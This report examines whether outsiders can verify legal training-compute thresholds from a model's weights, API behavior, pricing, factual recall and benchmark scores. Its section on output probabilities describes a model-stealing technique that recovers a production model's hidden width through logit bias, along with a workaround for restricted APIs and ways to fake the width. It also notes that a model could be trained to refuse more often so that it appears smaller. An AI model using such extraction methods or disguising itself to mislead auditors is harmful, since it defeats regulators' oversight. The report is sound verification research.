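# Can Checks on a Model's Properties Enforce Training-Compute Thresholds?

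## Compute thresholds and what a check on reported compute must show

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and several governments now use that number to decide which models carry extra legal duties. The European Union has set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois have set theirs at 10^26. A count of operations is practical for lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. But the developer is often the only party that knows the count. Anyone who doubts it has to estimate it from either records of the chips or the finished model.

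A model-property check is a test that uses only the finished model. The checker may examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its behavior through an API (the interface that outside software uses to send it requests), or its capabilities. How well these checks can enforce a compute threshold depends on exactly what the law counts and how much error the checker can tolerate.

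### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted according to the rule in the relevant law. The unit is the FLOP, which is one operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second, but here FLOP always means a number of operations.

For language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

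C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses to process one token), and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. The six is roughly the number of operations per active parameter for each training token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four.

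Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. If the developer trains the same model on 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

D counts a token every time the model sees it. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), training goes through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The Commission uses the total number of parameters for N, but it does so for dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, so putting the total into the formula overstates training compute. The overstatement is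 twentyfold for a model with a trillion parameters of which 50 billion are active.

The formula also omits the operations that relate each token to earlier text. These add little compute at ordinary text lengths but more when a developer trains on very long documents. The Commission also accepts hardware-based estimates, which multiply the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilization.

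### What each law counts, and who can check it

| Law | Threshold | Start | What the developer files | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Notification to the Commission's AI Office | AI Office, which can request information and evaluate the model |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | Public transparency report, with no compute figure required | Attorney General, through a civil suit |
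| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Transparency report and a disclosure statement, with no compute figure listed | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Transparency report and a disclosure statement, with no compute figure listed | Independent auditor; Attorney General |

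In early December 2026, then, only the European and Californian thresholds are in force.

Crossing the EU's compute threshold creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", as Slaughter and May noted in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This places the model among general-purpose models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, which can be before training starts, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A finding on compute puts the burden of argument on the provider but does not settle the model's status, because the provider can contest the classification and the Commission can also designate a model by its own decision.

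The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far it has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

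For the 10^25 threshold the European Commission counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning are in. So is the compute behind any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started from. If the developer trained on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the operations that generated it count too, including those spent on samples the developer threw away. Providers may leave out:

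- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- exploratory research and failed experiments;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning;
- the training of a parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs;
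- recomputation of intermediate results to save memory.

Every operation counts equally, whatever the numerical precision. A developer that moves to a faster, lower-precision number format gets no discount.

The rule on discarded samples can matter a good deal. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which is about two operations per active parameter. If a developer keeps one sample in ten, each token that reaches the training set takes twenty operations per parameter to produce and another six to train on, assuming the generating model is the same size as the new one. If a fifth of the training tokens are produced this way, the average compute per token rises from six operations per parameter to ten, and the countable total is 1.67 times what 6ND gives. The parameter count and the number of training tokens would not reveal this difference.

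Under a separate European rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know the original figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

AGORA's archived copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model in almost the same words. It is a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A base model trained with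 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then given 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold, although neither stage exceeds it alone. None of the three state statutes has a rule on synthetic data, reward models or recomputation.

They also lack a duty to report the number. California's transparency report must include such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer that considers itself below 10^26 files nothing, so the only thing to check is the absence of a filing. The civil penalties for failing to publish apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. In any case, only a handful of models were above 10^26 in July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

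All three statutes also cover a developer that has started training a frontier model, so a checker may have to assess a run that has not yet produced a finished model. A model-property check would then have no model to examine, except perhaps an intermediate version.

New York could fill the reporting gap without new legislation. Its new office prescribes the contents of the disclosure statement and can add reporting requirements by rule, so it could ask for a compute figure. Illinois instead requires an annual independent audit and gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary". But the audit tests compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, and only large frontier developers must hire an auditor, so a company that wrongly places itself under 10^26 would not hire one.

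Both thresholds could change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to revise the state's definition, taking into account whether outsiders can verify it.

### Recomputation: one run, two totals

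Counting rules can move a figure even when everyone agrees about what happened. The clearest case is recomputation.

During the forward pass, each layer of a model produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs again. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard most of them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches that layer. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per active parameter for each token, so each token requires eight instead of six. If a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a run without counting the repeated pass, the chips actually perform about 1.33 × 10^25.

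Under the Commission's guidelines, the right answer is 10^25 FLOP. California's statute leaves open whether "computing power" means the operations the training method needs or the operations the chips carried out. With full recomputation, a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule takes about 1.07 × 10^26 operations on the chips, so the model is a frontier model only under the second reading.

The ambiguity matters most when a checker compares different kinds of evidence. Billing and power records reflect the operations that the chips performed, while an estimate from parameters and tokens gives 6ND. The two totals can differ by a third even if nobody misreported anything. A checker has to find out which total the developer declared before treating any gap as suspicious.

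### The allowed margin, and errors as factors

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute, so long as, in their best judgment, the true figure is within 30 percent of the reported estimate. It allows this because precise figures can be hard to get, for instance when a provider has to estimate compute before training is complete. It expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

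A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have a true total anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The top of that range is above the threshold. A provider with a true total of 10^25 could report as little as about 7.7 × 10^24 and also be within the margin.

This tolerance is the natural standard for an outside check, since it is the only one any of the four regimes sets. It is slightly loose because the phrase "best judgment" ties it to what the provider reasonably believed. A checker who finds a figure wrong by half has shown that the estimate was bad, but not yet that it was dishonest, and would naturally ask next for the documented assumptions. The guidelines are also not legally binding, although the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The state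 laws allow no margin, so on paper a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is over the threshold.

Large errors are easier to compare as factors than as percentages. An estimate at a tenth of the true value is 90 percent too low and one at ten times the true value is 900 percent too high, but for the purposes here they are equally far off, since both are wrong by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, and a factor of thirty is about one and a half. The Commission's upper margin, a factor of 1.3, is 0.11 of an order of magnitude. Full recomputation, at a factor of 1.33, falls slightly outside that margin.

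Expressing errors as factors also suits the arithmetic, because training compute is a product and errors in a product multiply. If a checker overestimates N by a factor of two and D by a factor of three, the result is six times too high. If the checker overestimates one and underestimates the other by the same factors, the errors partly cancel and the result is off by a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent and typically this large, the combined error is typically a factor of about 3.7.

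### The threshold question and the underreporting question

An authority may want to know whether a model's true training compute exceeds the legal threshold (the threshold question) or whether it exceeds the amount the developer reported (the underreporting question). These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers for the same model.

A developer might report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25. The report is within the 30 percent margin, but it puts the model under the European threshold of 10^25 when the model is actually over it. A second developer might report 2 × 10^24 when the true figure is 6 × 10^24. That report is too low by a factor of three, well outside the margin, but the model is under the European threshold either way. A third might report 3 × 10^25 when the true figure is 3 × 10^26. This is gross underreporting, meaning a report of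 a tenth or less of the true figure. It doesn't change the model's status in Europe, where both figures are over the threshold, but it puts the model under California's threshold when the model is actually over it.

The two questions also require different evidence. Suppose a checker's estimate is accurate to within a factor of three either way, and a developer has reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP. With the margin, that report is compatible with a true figure of up to 6.5 × 10^24. If the estimate is 2 × 10^25, the true figure could be as low as about 6.7 × 10^24. That is just above the 6.5 × 10^24 limit, so the checker has grounds to allege underreporting. But it is also below the 10^25 threshold, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the developer crossed it. The same method would establish that only if the estimate exceeded 3 × 10^25.

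How accurate an estimate must be to place a model above or below a threshold depends on how far the model's training compute is from that threshold. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of thirty is enough to place a model trained with 10^27 FLOP above a threshold of 10^25. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is hard to classify even for its own developer, whose permitted error is larger than the distance to the threshold. For detecting underreporting, the accuracy needed depends only on the ratio of true to reported compute.

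European authorities can ask both whether a model's training compute exceeded the threshold and whether it matches the figure the developer filed. Authorities in the American states can usually ask only the first question, because they have no filed figure to compare with. The developer may have given a figure in its European notification, but the Commission has to keep such information confidential.

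### Sources of evidence

Evidence of training compute can come from the finished model's weights, its behavior through an API, and its capabilities. A large training run also leaves records outside the model: bills for chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), inventories of the chips a developer owns or rents, and records of power consumption.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write mainly about treaties between states, though they expect many of the same methods to work for domestic regulation. They add several more methods, including inspections of data centers, chip registries, partial re-running of declared workloads by a verifier, interviews and whistleblowers. They also describe compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of everything its chips have done to show that too few chip-hours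 remain for a hidden training run.

The state laws give whistleblowers some legal protection, but it only partly suits compute reporting. California's new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who run the training cluster are the most likely to know how many chip-hours a model took, but they may well fall outside that group and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

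## Estimating training compute from weights and API behavior

A checker who has no chip records can try to estimate training compute, C, from the model itself, using the formula C ≈ 6ND. The weights give N, the number of active parameters, almost exactly, but the checker has to guess D, the number of training tokens, and that guess causes most of the error. A checker who has only API access has to estimate N as well.

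### Counting parameters

*Estimation*, the methods page for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives a parameter count for each common type of layer. The checker finds the model's layers in its configuration file, works out the count for each and adds up the counts.

A language model is a stack of layers with nearly the same shape. Its width, d, is the number of values that represent a token as it passes between layers. Each layer has an attention block, which relates the token to earlier text, and a feed-forward block, which processes the token on its own and usually holds most of the parameters.

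Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. In each layer, the attention block has two matrices of 16,384 × 16,384 and two that are a sixteenth of that size, for a total of 0.57 billion parameters. The feed-forward block has three matrices of 16,384 × 53,248, or 2.62 billion parameters. That makes 3.19 billion per layer and about 402 billion across all 126. The input and output tables, which convert tokens to numbers and back, add another 4 billion, bringing the total to about 406 billion. As a cross-check, the model's files should take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

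For a dense model, this total is N. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel feed-forward blocks (the experts) instead of one in most of its layers, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The configuration file gives the number of experts and how many the router picks, so the checker counts the parts that every token uses and adds only the chosen experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active.

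The share of parameters that are active varies a lot between mixture-of-experts models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested 16 open models of this kind. Six of them have both their total and active parameter counts in their names, and the active share in those six ranges from about 4 to 16 percent. A checker with only API access has to guess this share unless it also has the weights.

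The checker can also use the configuration file to add the attention operations that 6ND leaves out. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI's layer formula gives an extra 8 percent on texts of 8,192 tokens and an extra 134 percent on texts of 131,072 tokens. About half of each figure is a better estimate, because the formula assumes that every token attends to the whole text, while in language models a token attends only to what came before it. Developers usually do most of their training on the shorter texts, so the correction is usually small.

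Even estimates made from the weights can be wrong, because the weights describe only the finished model. Some developers train a large model and then prune it, removing parameters that contribute little. If a developer removed half the parameters near the end of training, an estimate based on the remaining ones would be about half the true compute.

### The missing token count

Once the checker has N, the only unknown left in the formula is D. Two models show how much the compute estimate depends on D. They serve as examples because their developers disclosed the token count. Neither model is anywhere near today's frontier.

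Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published total.

Suppose Meta had kept the token count secret. The checker could still turn the formula around and ask how many tokens would bring a model of this size to the threshold:

D = 10^25 / (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 trillion tokens

So the model is over the European threshold if it was trained on more than 4.1 trillion tokens, or about 10 per parameter, which is very little for a model of its generation. To deny crossing the threshold, a developer would have to claim that it trained a very large model on that little data. The weights alone are therefore strong evidence that the model is over the European threshold. They don't show whether it is over the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which it would reach at 41 trillion tokens,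 because a developer could plausibly use that many.

Qwen3-32B is a dense model with 32.8 billion parameters that Alibaba released in April 2025. Alibaba reported 36 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would have crossed the European threshold at 51 trillion tokens, so its size alone is very weak evidence of whether it is above or below that threshold.

If a developer hasn't disclosed the number of training tokens, a checker might estimate it using the old rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The rule comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more tokens. For Qwen3-32B, the rule gives 656 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which are too low by a factor of about 55. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 8.1 trillion tokens, which is too low by a factor of only 1.9.

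The rule fails because it accounts only for the cost of training. A developer also pays to run the model for users, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. It therefore makes sense to train a small model far longer than the rule suggests, and the rule tends to be further off for smaller models. A checker who applied it to every model would systematically underestimate the training compute of small ones.

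Guessing the number of training tokens directly is probably better than estimating it from the parameter count. The two disclosed token counts, 15.6 and 36 trillion, differ by a factor of 2.3, while the two ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 28. Large developers draw on much the same public text and tend to use most of what they consider good enough, whatever the size of the model. A checker could take a range such as 10 to 50 trillion tokens from disclosures of the same period. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 22 trillion, a factor of 2.2 from either end. The range is a judgment based on a few open models, and a developer that repeats its data many times or generates a lot of synthetic text could be well outside it.

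Held-out loss is one way to narrow the token count. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and the checker measures it on text that the developer can't have trained on, such as documents written after the model's release. More training tokens mean lower loss, so with N known, a fitted curve converts the measured loss into a token count. The trouble is that the curve is nearly flat for heavily trained models. The Chinchilla study fitted this formula:

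loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model like Qwen3-32B, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, and halving the number of training tokens raises it by less than 1 percent. A 1 percent error in the checker's figure for the loss therefore puts the estimated token count off by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The formula's constants also depend on the developer's training text and tokenizer, and fine-tuning changes how well a model predicts ordinary documents. Without reference models from the same developer, an estimate based on loss may be no better than the guess of 10 to 50 trillion tokens.

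An estimate based on the correct token count still omits some compute. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers and learns from their scores, but the finished weights contain no record of how many it generated. They also contain no record of synthetic training text that the developer generated and discarded, although the compute used to generate it counts under the European rule. These omissions always make the estimate too low.

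### Width from output probabilities

Most models whose weights are secret are available only through an API, so outsiders have tried to infer N from the models' responses. In 2024, two research groups independently found that they could calculate a model's exact width from its output probabilities.

The method uses the last step of the model's calculation. After processing a text, a language model holds d numbers that represent what should come next. It multiplies them by a large matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but only d of the scores can vary independently because they are all computed from the same d numbers.

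A checker can exploit this in three steps:

1. Send the model more than d different prompts and collect the full list of scores for each.
2. Stack the lists into a table, with one row per prompt.
3. Find the table's rank, meaning how many rows are not combinations of the others.

The rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches d and then stops. Rounding errors blur this slightly, so in practice the checker computes the table's singular values and looks for a sudden drop. These values measure how much each independent direction contributes. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of significant singular values rose until they had sent 2,048 queries and then stopped rising.

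Commercial APIs returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they also let users add an amount, called a logit bias, to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. They could then calculate how each of the four scores differed from the reference token's score. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the full list of scores.

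With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also recovered the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked them not to publish the last two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found the drop in singular values between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Because corrupted outputs can only raise the measured width, and developers usually choose powers of two, they guessed the true width was 4,096.

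Width alone doesn't determine the parameter count, N. In a dense model, N grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, and the output scores don't show the number of layers. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and they guessed a similar number of active parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo. But Qwen3-235B-A22B has the same width, with three times as many active parameters as a typical 7-billion-parameter model and more than thirty times as many in total.

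A developer could also fake the measured width. Carlini and colleagues showed that adding random numbers to the last step makes GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. The change barely affects the model's predictions.

Providers have since closed most of this route. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers returned a probability only for the token the model output and no longer offered logit bias.

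Ellis and colleagues found a way around the restrictions, but it is expensive and much less accurate. They send 20,000 short prompts of random characters, which spread the model's probabilities so widely that almost any token might come next. They repeat each prompt up to a million times and record the probability of each token returned. They then discard prompts and tokens with missing values, which leaves a complete table, and look for its rank as before. The rank is only approximate because the sharp drop becomes a gentle bend.

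On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23 percent on average. It was exactly right for four models and off by 49 to 64 percent for the hardest ones. The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens.

An authority with inspection powers can avoid these restrictions. The EU's AI Office, for example, could ask a provider for the parameter count and for temporary access to the full scores. It could then use the original method to test cheaply whether the model behind the API has the declared width. Researchers, journalists and competitors can't do this, and neither can an authority that has yet to open an inquiry.

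### Speed and price

Speed and price are harder to hide than probabilities, and both depend on the number of active parameters. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and the provider has to pay for the chips that perform them.

The price of input tokens is the simplest place to start, because a model processes a whole prompt in parallel and the main limit is how fast the chips can do arithmetic. The estimate is:

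N ≈ P × (1 − m) × F × u / (2 × H)

P is the price per input token, m is the provider's profit margin as a share of the price, F is the number of operations a chip could perform in an hour at peak speed, u is utilization, and H is the cost of a chip-hour. Suppose a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and keeps half as profit. Its chips cost $2 an hour each, have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and run at 40 percent utilization. The formula then gives 180 billion active parameters.

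The price is public, but the other inputs are assumptions. If the margin is 85 percent and utilization is 30 percent, the estimate falls to about 40 billion. If the margin is 30 percent, utilization is 60 percent, and the chips run twice as fast because the provider uses a lower-precision number format, it rises to about 760 billion. Both estimates hold the cost of a chip-hour fixed, and each differs from the middle estimate by a factor of about 4.

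The estimate is most sensitive to the assumed margin when the margin is high. Assuming 90 percent instead of 80 percent cuts the estimate in half, and outsiders rarely know a margin that precisely. Price changes are also hard to interpret. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.5, but a smaller model, cheaper chips or a lower margin could explain the cut.

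Output tokens add the problem of batching. A model usually generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory for each token. Providers batch many users' requests so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. The cost per output token therefore depends heavily on the batch size, which the provider doesn't publish. It also depends on conversation length, because the chips must read stored data about each user's earlier text separately.

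Output speed has the same weakness. Eight chips that each read 3 terabytes per second can read 300 gigabytes of weights 80 times a second. A checker who sees 80 tokens per second and assumes eight such chips would conclude that the model reads at most 300 gigabytes per token, or 300 billion parameters at one byte each. But many providers use speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens, a model three times as large could run at the same speed. The checker also has to guess the number of chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, a large batch sends different users' tokens to different experts, so the chips read most of the model's weights, and speed depends more on total parameters than on active ones.

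Ellis and colleagues tried to remove some of these unknowns by measuring how long a model takes to produce its first token after a long prompt. Attention takes up most of the computation when the prompt is long, so the time grows with the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length. They fitted this relation to models of known size, used it to estimate the target's number of layers, and calculated its parameter count from the layers and width. For models above 3 billion parameters, the count was off by about 53 percent on average when they knew the width and about 65 percent when they had to estimate it.

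The researchers ran those tests on hardware they controlled. They did not test the timing method on mixture-of-experts models as providers deploy them, and the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different fit from the rest. The error would probably be larger on a commercial service, because the checker wouldn't know which chips the provider used and waiting in a queue would add to the measured time.

### Factual recall

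Another approach measures how many facts a model can recall, without examining the hardware. A model has to store an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a small museum, in its parameters because it can't derive the fact by reasoning. A model with more parameters can store more facts.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, built a test of 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. He ran it on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, so a closed model's score can be used to estimate its size.

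To measure the error, Li predicted the size of each open model from a line fitted to the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72 percent of the models and a factor of three for 86 percent. The 90 percent range was a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Li puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at a factor of two or more. He considers his own method less precise, though the example above suggests that estimates from price can be just as imprecise.

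The score correlates more closely with total parameters than with active ones, since a mixture-of-experts model stores facts across all its experts. Training compute depends on active parameters, so the checker still has to guess what share of the total is active.

The method also treats refusals as missing knowledge. Because the score rises 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, a model that declines to answer a tenth of the questions it could have got right appears about four times smaller than it is. The method's estimate was about 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 236 billion for Opus 4.8, a decline Li attributes to more frequent refusals. A developer could make its model look smaller by training it to say "I don't know" more often.

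Estimates for closed models have already changed a lot. Li's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the work and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Removing the floor at zero also widened the 90 percent range from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7. Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and estimates GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

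The stated range of 3.2 should therefore count as a minimum. It reflects how far open models scatter around the line, but not how much the line moves when the researcher changes the scoring. Also, only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters, while many of the closed models seem to be that large.

Nikolić used famous texts instead of obscure facts to estimate model size. He gave models short fragments of 37 works, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and counted how often they predicted the next word correctly. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in accuracy between models should mostly reflect size. When he estimated the size of each of 19 dense models from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

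Results were much worse for mixture-of-experts models, for which Nikolić claims only lower bounds. For 16 open models, the bounds ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true parameter count. All 16 were valid, but they varied too much for a single multiplier to turn them into estimates. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, his lower bound is 111 billion parameters, while Li's central estimate is about 2.2 trillion. The two results are consistent, but a checker would learn little from comparing them.

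### How the errors combine

Suppose a factual-recall test suggests that a closed model has 2 trillion total parameters, and the checker assumes it is a mixture-of-experts model. If the checker also assumes that about 8 percent of the parameters are active, the middle of the 4 to 16 percent range, the model has roughly 150 billion active parameters. Training it on 22 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

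The errors are about 0.5 orders of magnitude for total parameters, 0.3 for the active share and 0.35 for the token count. If they are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.68, or a factor of about 4.8. The true figure could be anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it can't show that the model crossed the threshold because the range extends below it.

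Having the weights removes the first two errors. The guess about tokens still leaves an error of a factor of 2.2, plus whatever compute the developer used for reinforcement learning and discarded samples. Epoch AI sorts the estimates in its database into classes with 90 percent ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. A weights-based estimate with a sensible guess for the tokens might fit the first class. An API-based estimate belongs in the second, or possibly the third if the checker also has to guess whether the model is dense.

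The table gives the error that each unknown adds to a compute estimate. An error of 0.3 is a factor of two.

| Unknown | How the checker fills it in | Error, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Counting layers and chosen experts in the weights | Under 0.01 |
| Active parameters | Exact width, from full output scores | About 0.5, judging by models with a width of 4,096 |
| Active parameters | Price per input token | About 0.6 |
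| Parameters of a dense model | Restricted API and timing (Ellis and colleagues) | 0.2 if too high, 0.5 if too low |
| Total parameters | Factual recall (Li) | At least 0.5 |
| Total parameters | Memorized popular texts (Nikolić) | Up to 0.3 for dense models; 0.1 to 1.0 too low for mixture-of-experts models |
| Active share, when only the total is known | Middle of the range for open models | 0.3 |
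| Active share, when only the total is known | Treating all parameters as active | 0.8 to 1.4 too high |
| Training tokens | Disclosed counts from the same period | About 0.35 |
| Training tokens | 20 tokens per parameter | 0.3 too low for Llama 3.1 405B; 1.7 too low for Qwen3-32B |
| Training tokens | Held-out loss, with a 1 percent error in the loss | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Attention operations | Left out | 0.02 too low at 8,192 tokens of text; 0.2 too low at 131,072 |
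| Discarded synthetic samples | Left out | 0.2 too low if a fifth of the tokens are synthetic and the developer keeps one sample in ten |

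## Estimating training compute from capabilities

Models trained with more compute usually do better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A checker can therefore estimate a model's training compute from its scores. This takes only ordinary access to the model and doesn't require guessing the number of active parameters or training tokens. However, the checker has to guess the developer's algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability the developer got from a given amount of compute. That guess can be wrong by far more than a factor of ten.

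### From scores to compute

Epoch AI uses this method when a developer has disclosed little about a model's design, data or hardware. The steps are:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4.
2. Keep only the reference models whose efficiency is close to the target's. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI kept those about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better.
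3. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against the logarithm of training compute. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near full marks.
4. Take the target's score on each benchmark and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches it.
5. Cross-validate, by leaving out some of the scores and checking that the estimates stay reasonable.
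6. Combine the result with any other information about the developer's computing resources.

Choosing reference models of similar efficiency is hard because outsiders don't know how efficient a closed developer is. In practice, a checker would probably choose them by release date.

Cross-validation can also miss errors, because it tests whether different benchmarks give similar estimates. If the developer's methods raised every score, all the benchmarks can give the same wrong estimate. A stricter test is to leave out all of one developer's models, or the newest year of models, and measure how far off the estimates for them are.

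A checker who takes reference models from Epoch AI's database must also remove those whose compute Epoch AI estimated from benchmarks. Otherwise the checker would be fitting the curve partly to earlier results of the same method. The database records how Epoch AI made each estimate, so removing these models is easy.

### A worked example

Suppose the fitted curve for some benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 24)))

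where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The curve reaches 50 percent at 10^24 FLOP, 88 percent at 10^25 and 98 percent at 10^26. To get compute from a score, the checker turns it around:

x = 24 + ½ × ln(score / (1 − score))

| Score | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 52% | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 97% | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 99% | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

Scoring two percentage points higher, which means four more correct answers on a 200-question benchmark, raises the compute estimate by 10 percent in the middle of the curve. Near the top, the same gain multiplies the estimate by 3.6 and takes it above the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

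Mistakes in the benchmark matter for the same reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) notes that some benchmarks have high error rates, which limit the score a model can reach. If 3 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97 percent, and the compute estimated from that score is 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, however much the developer used.

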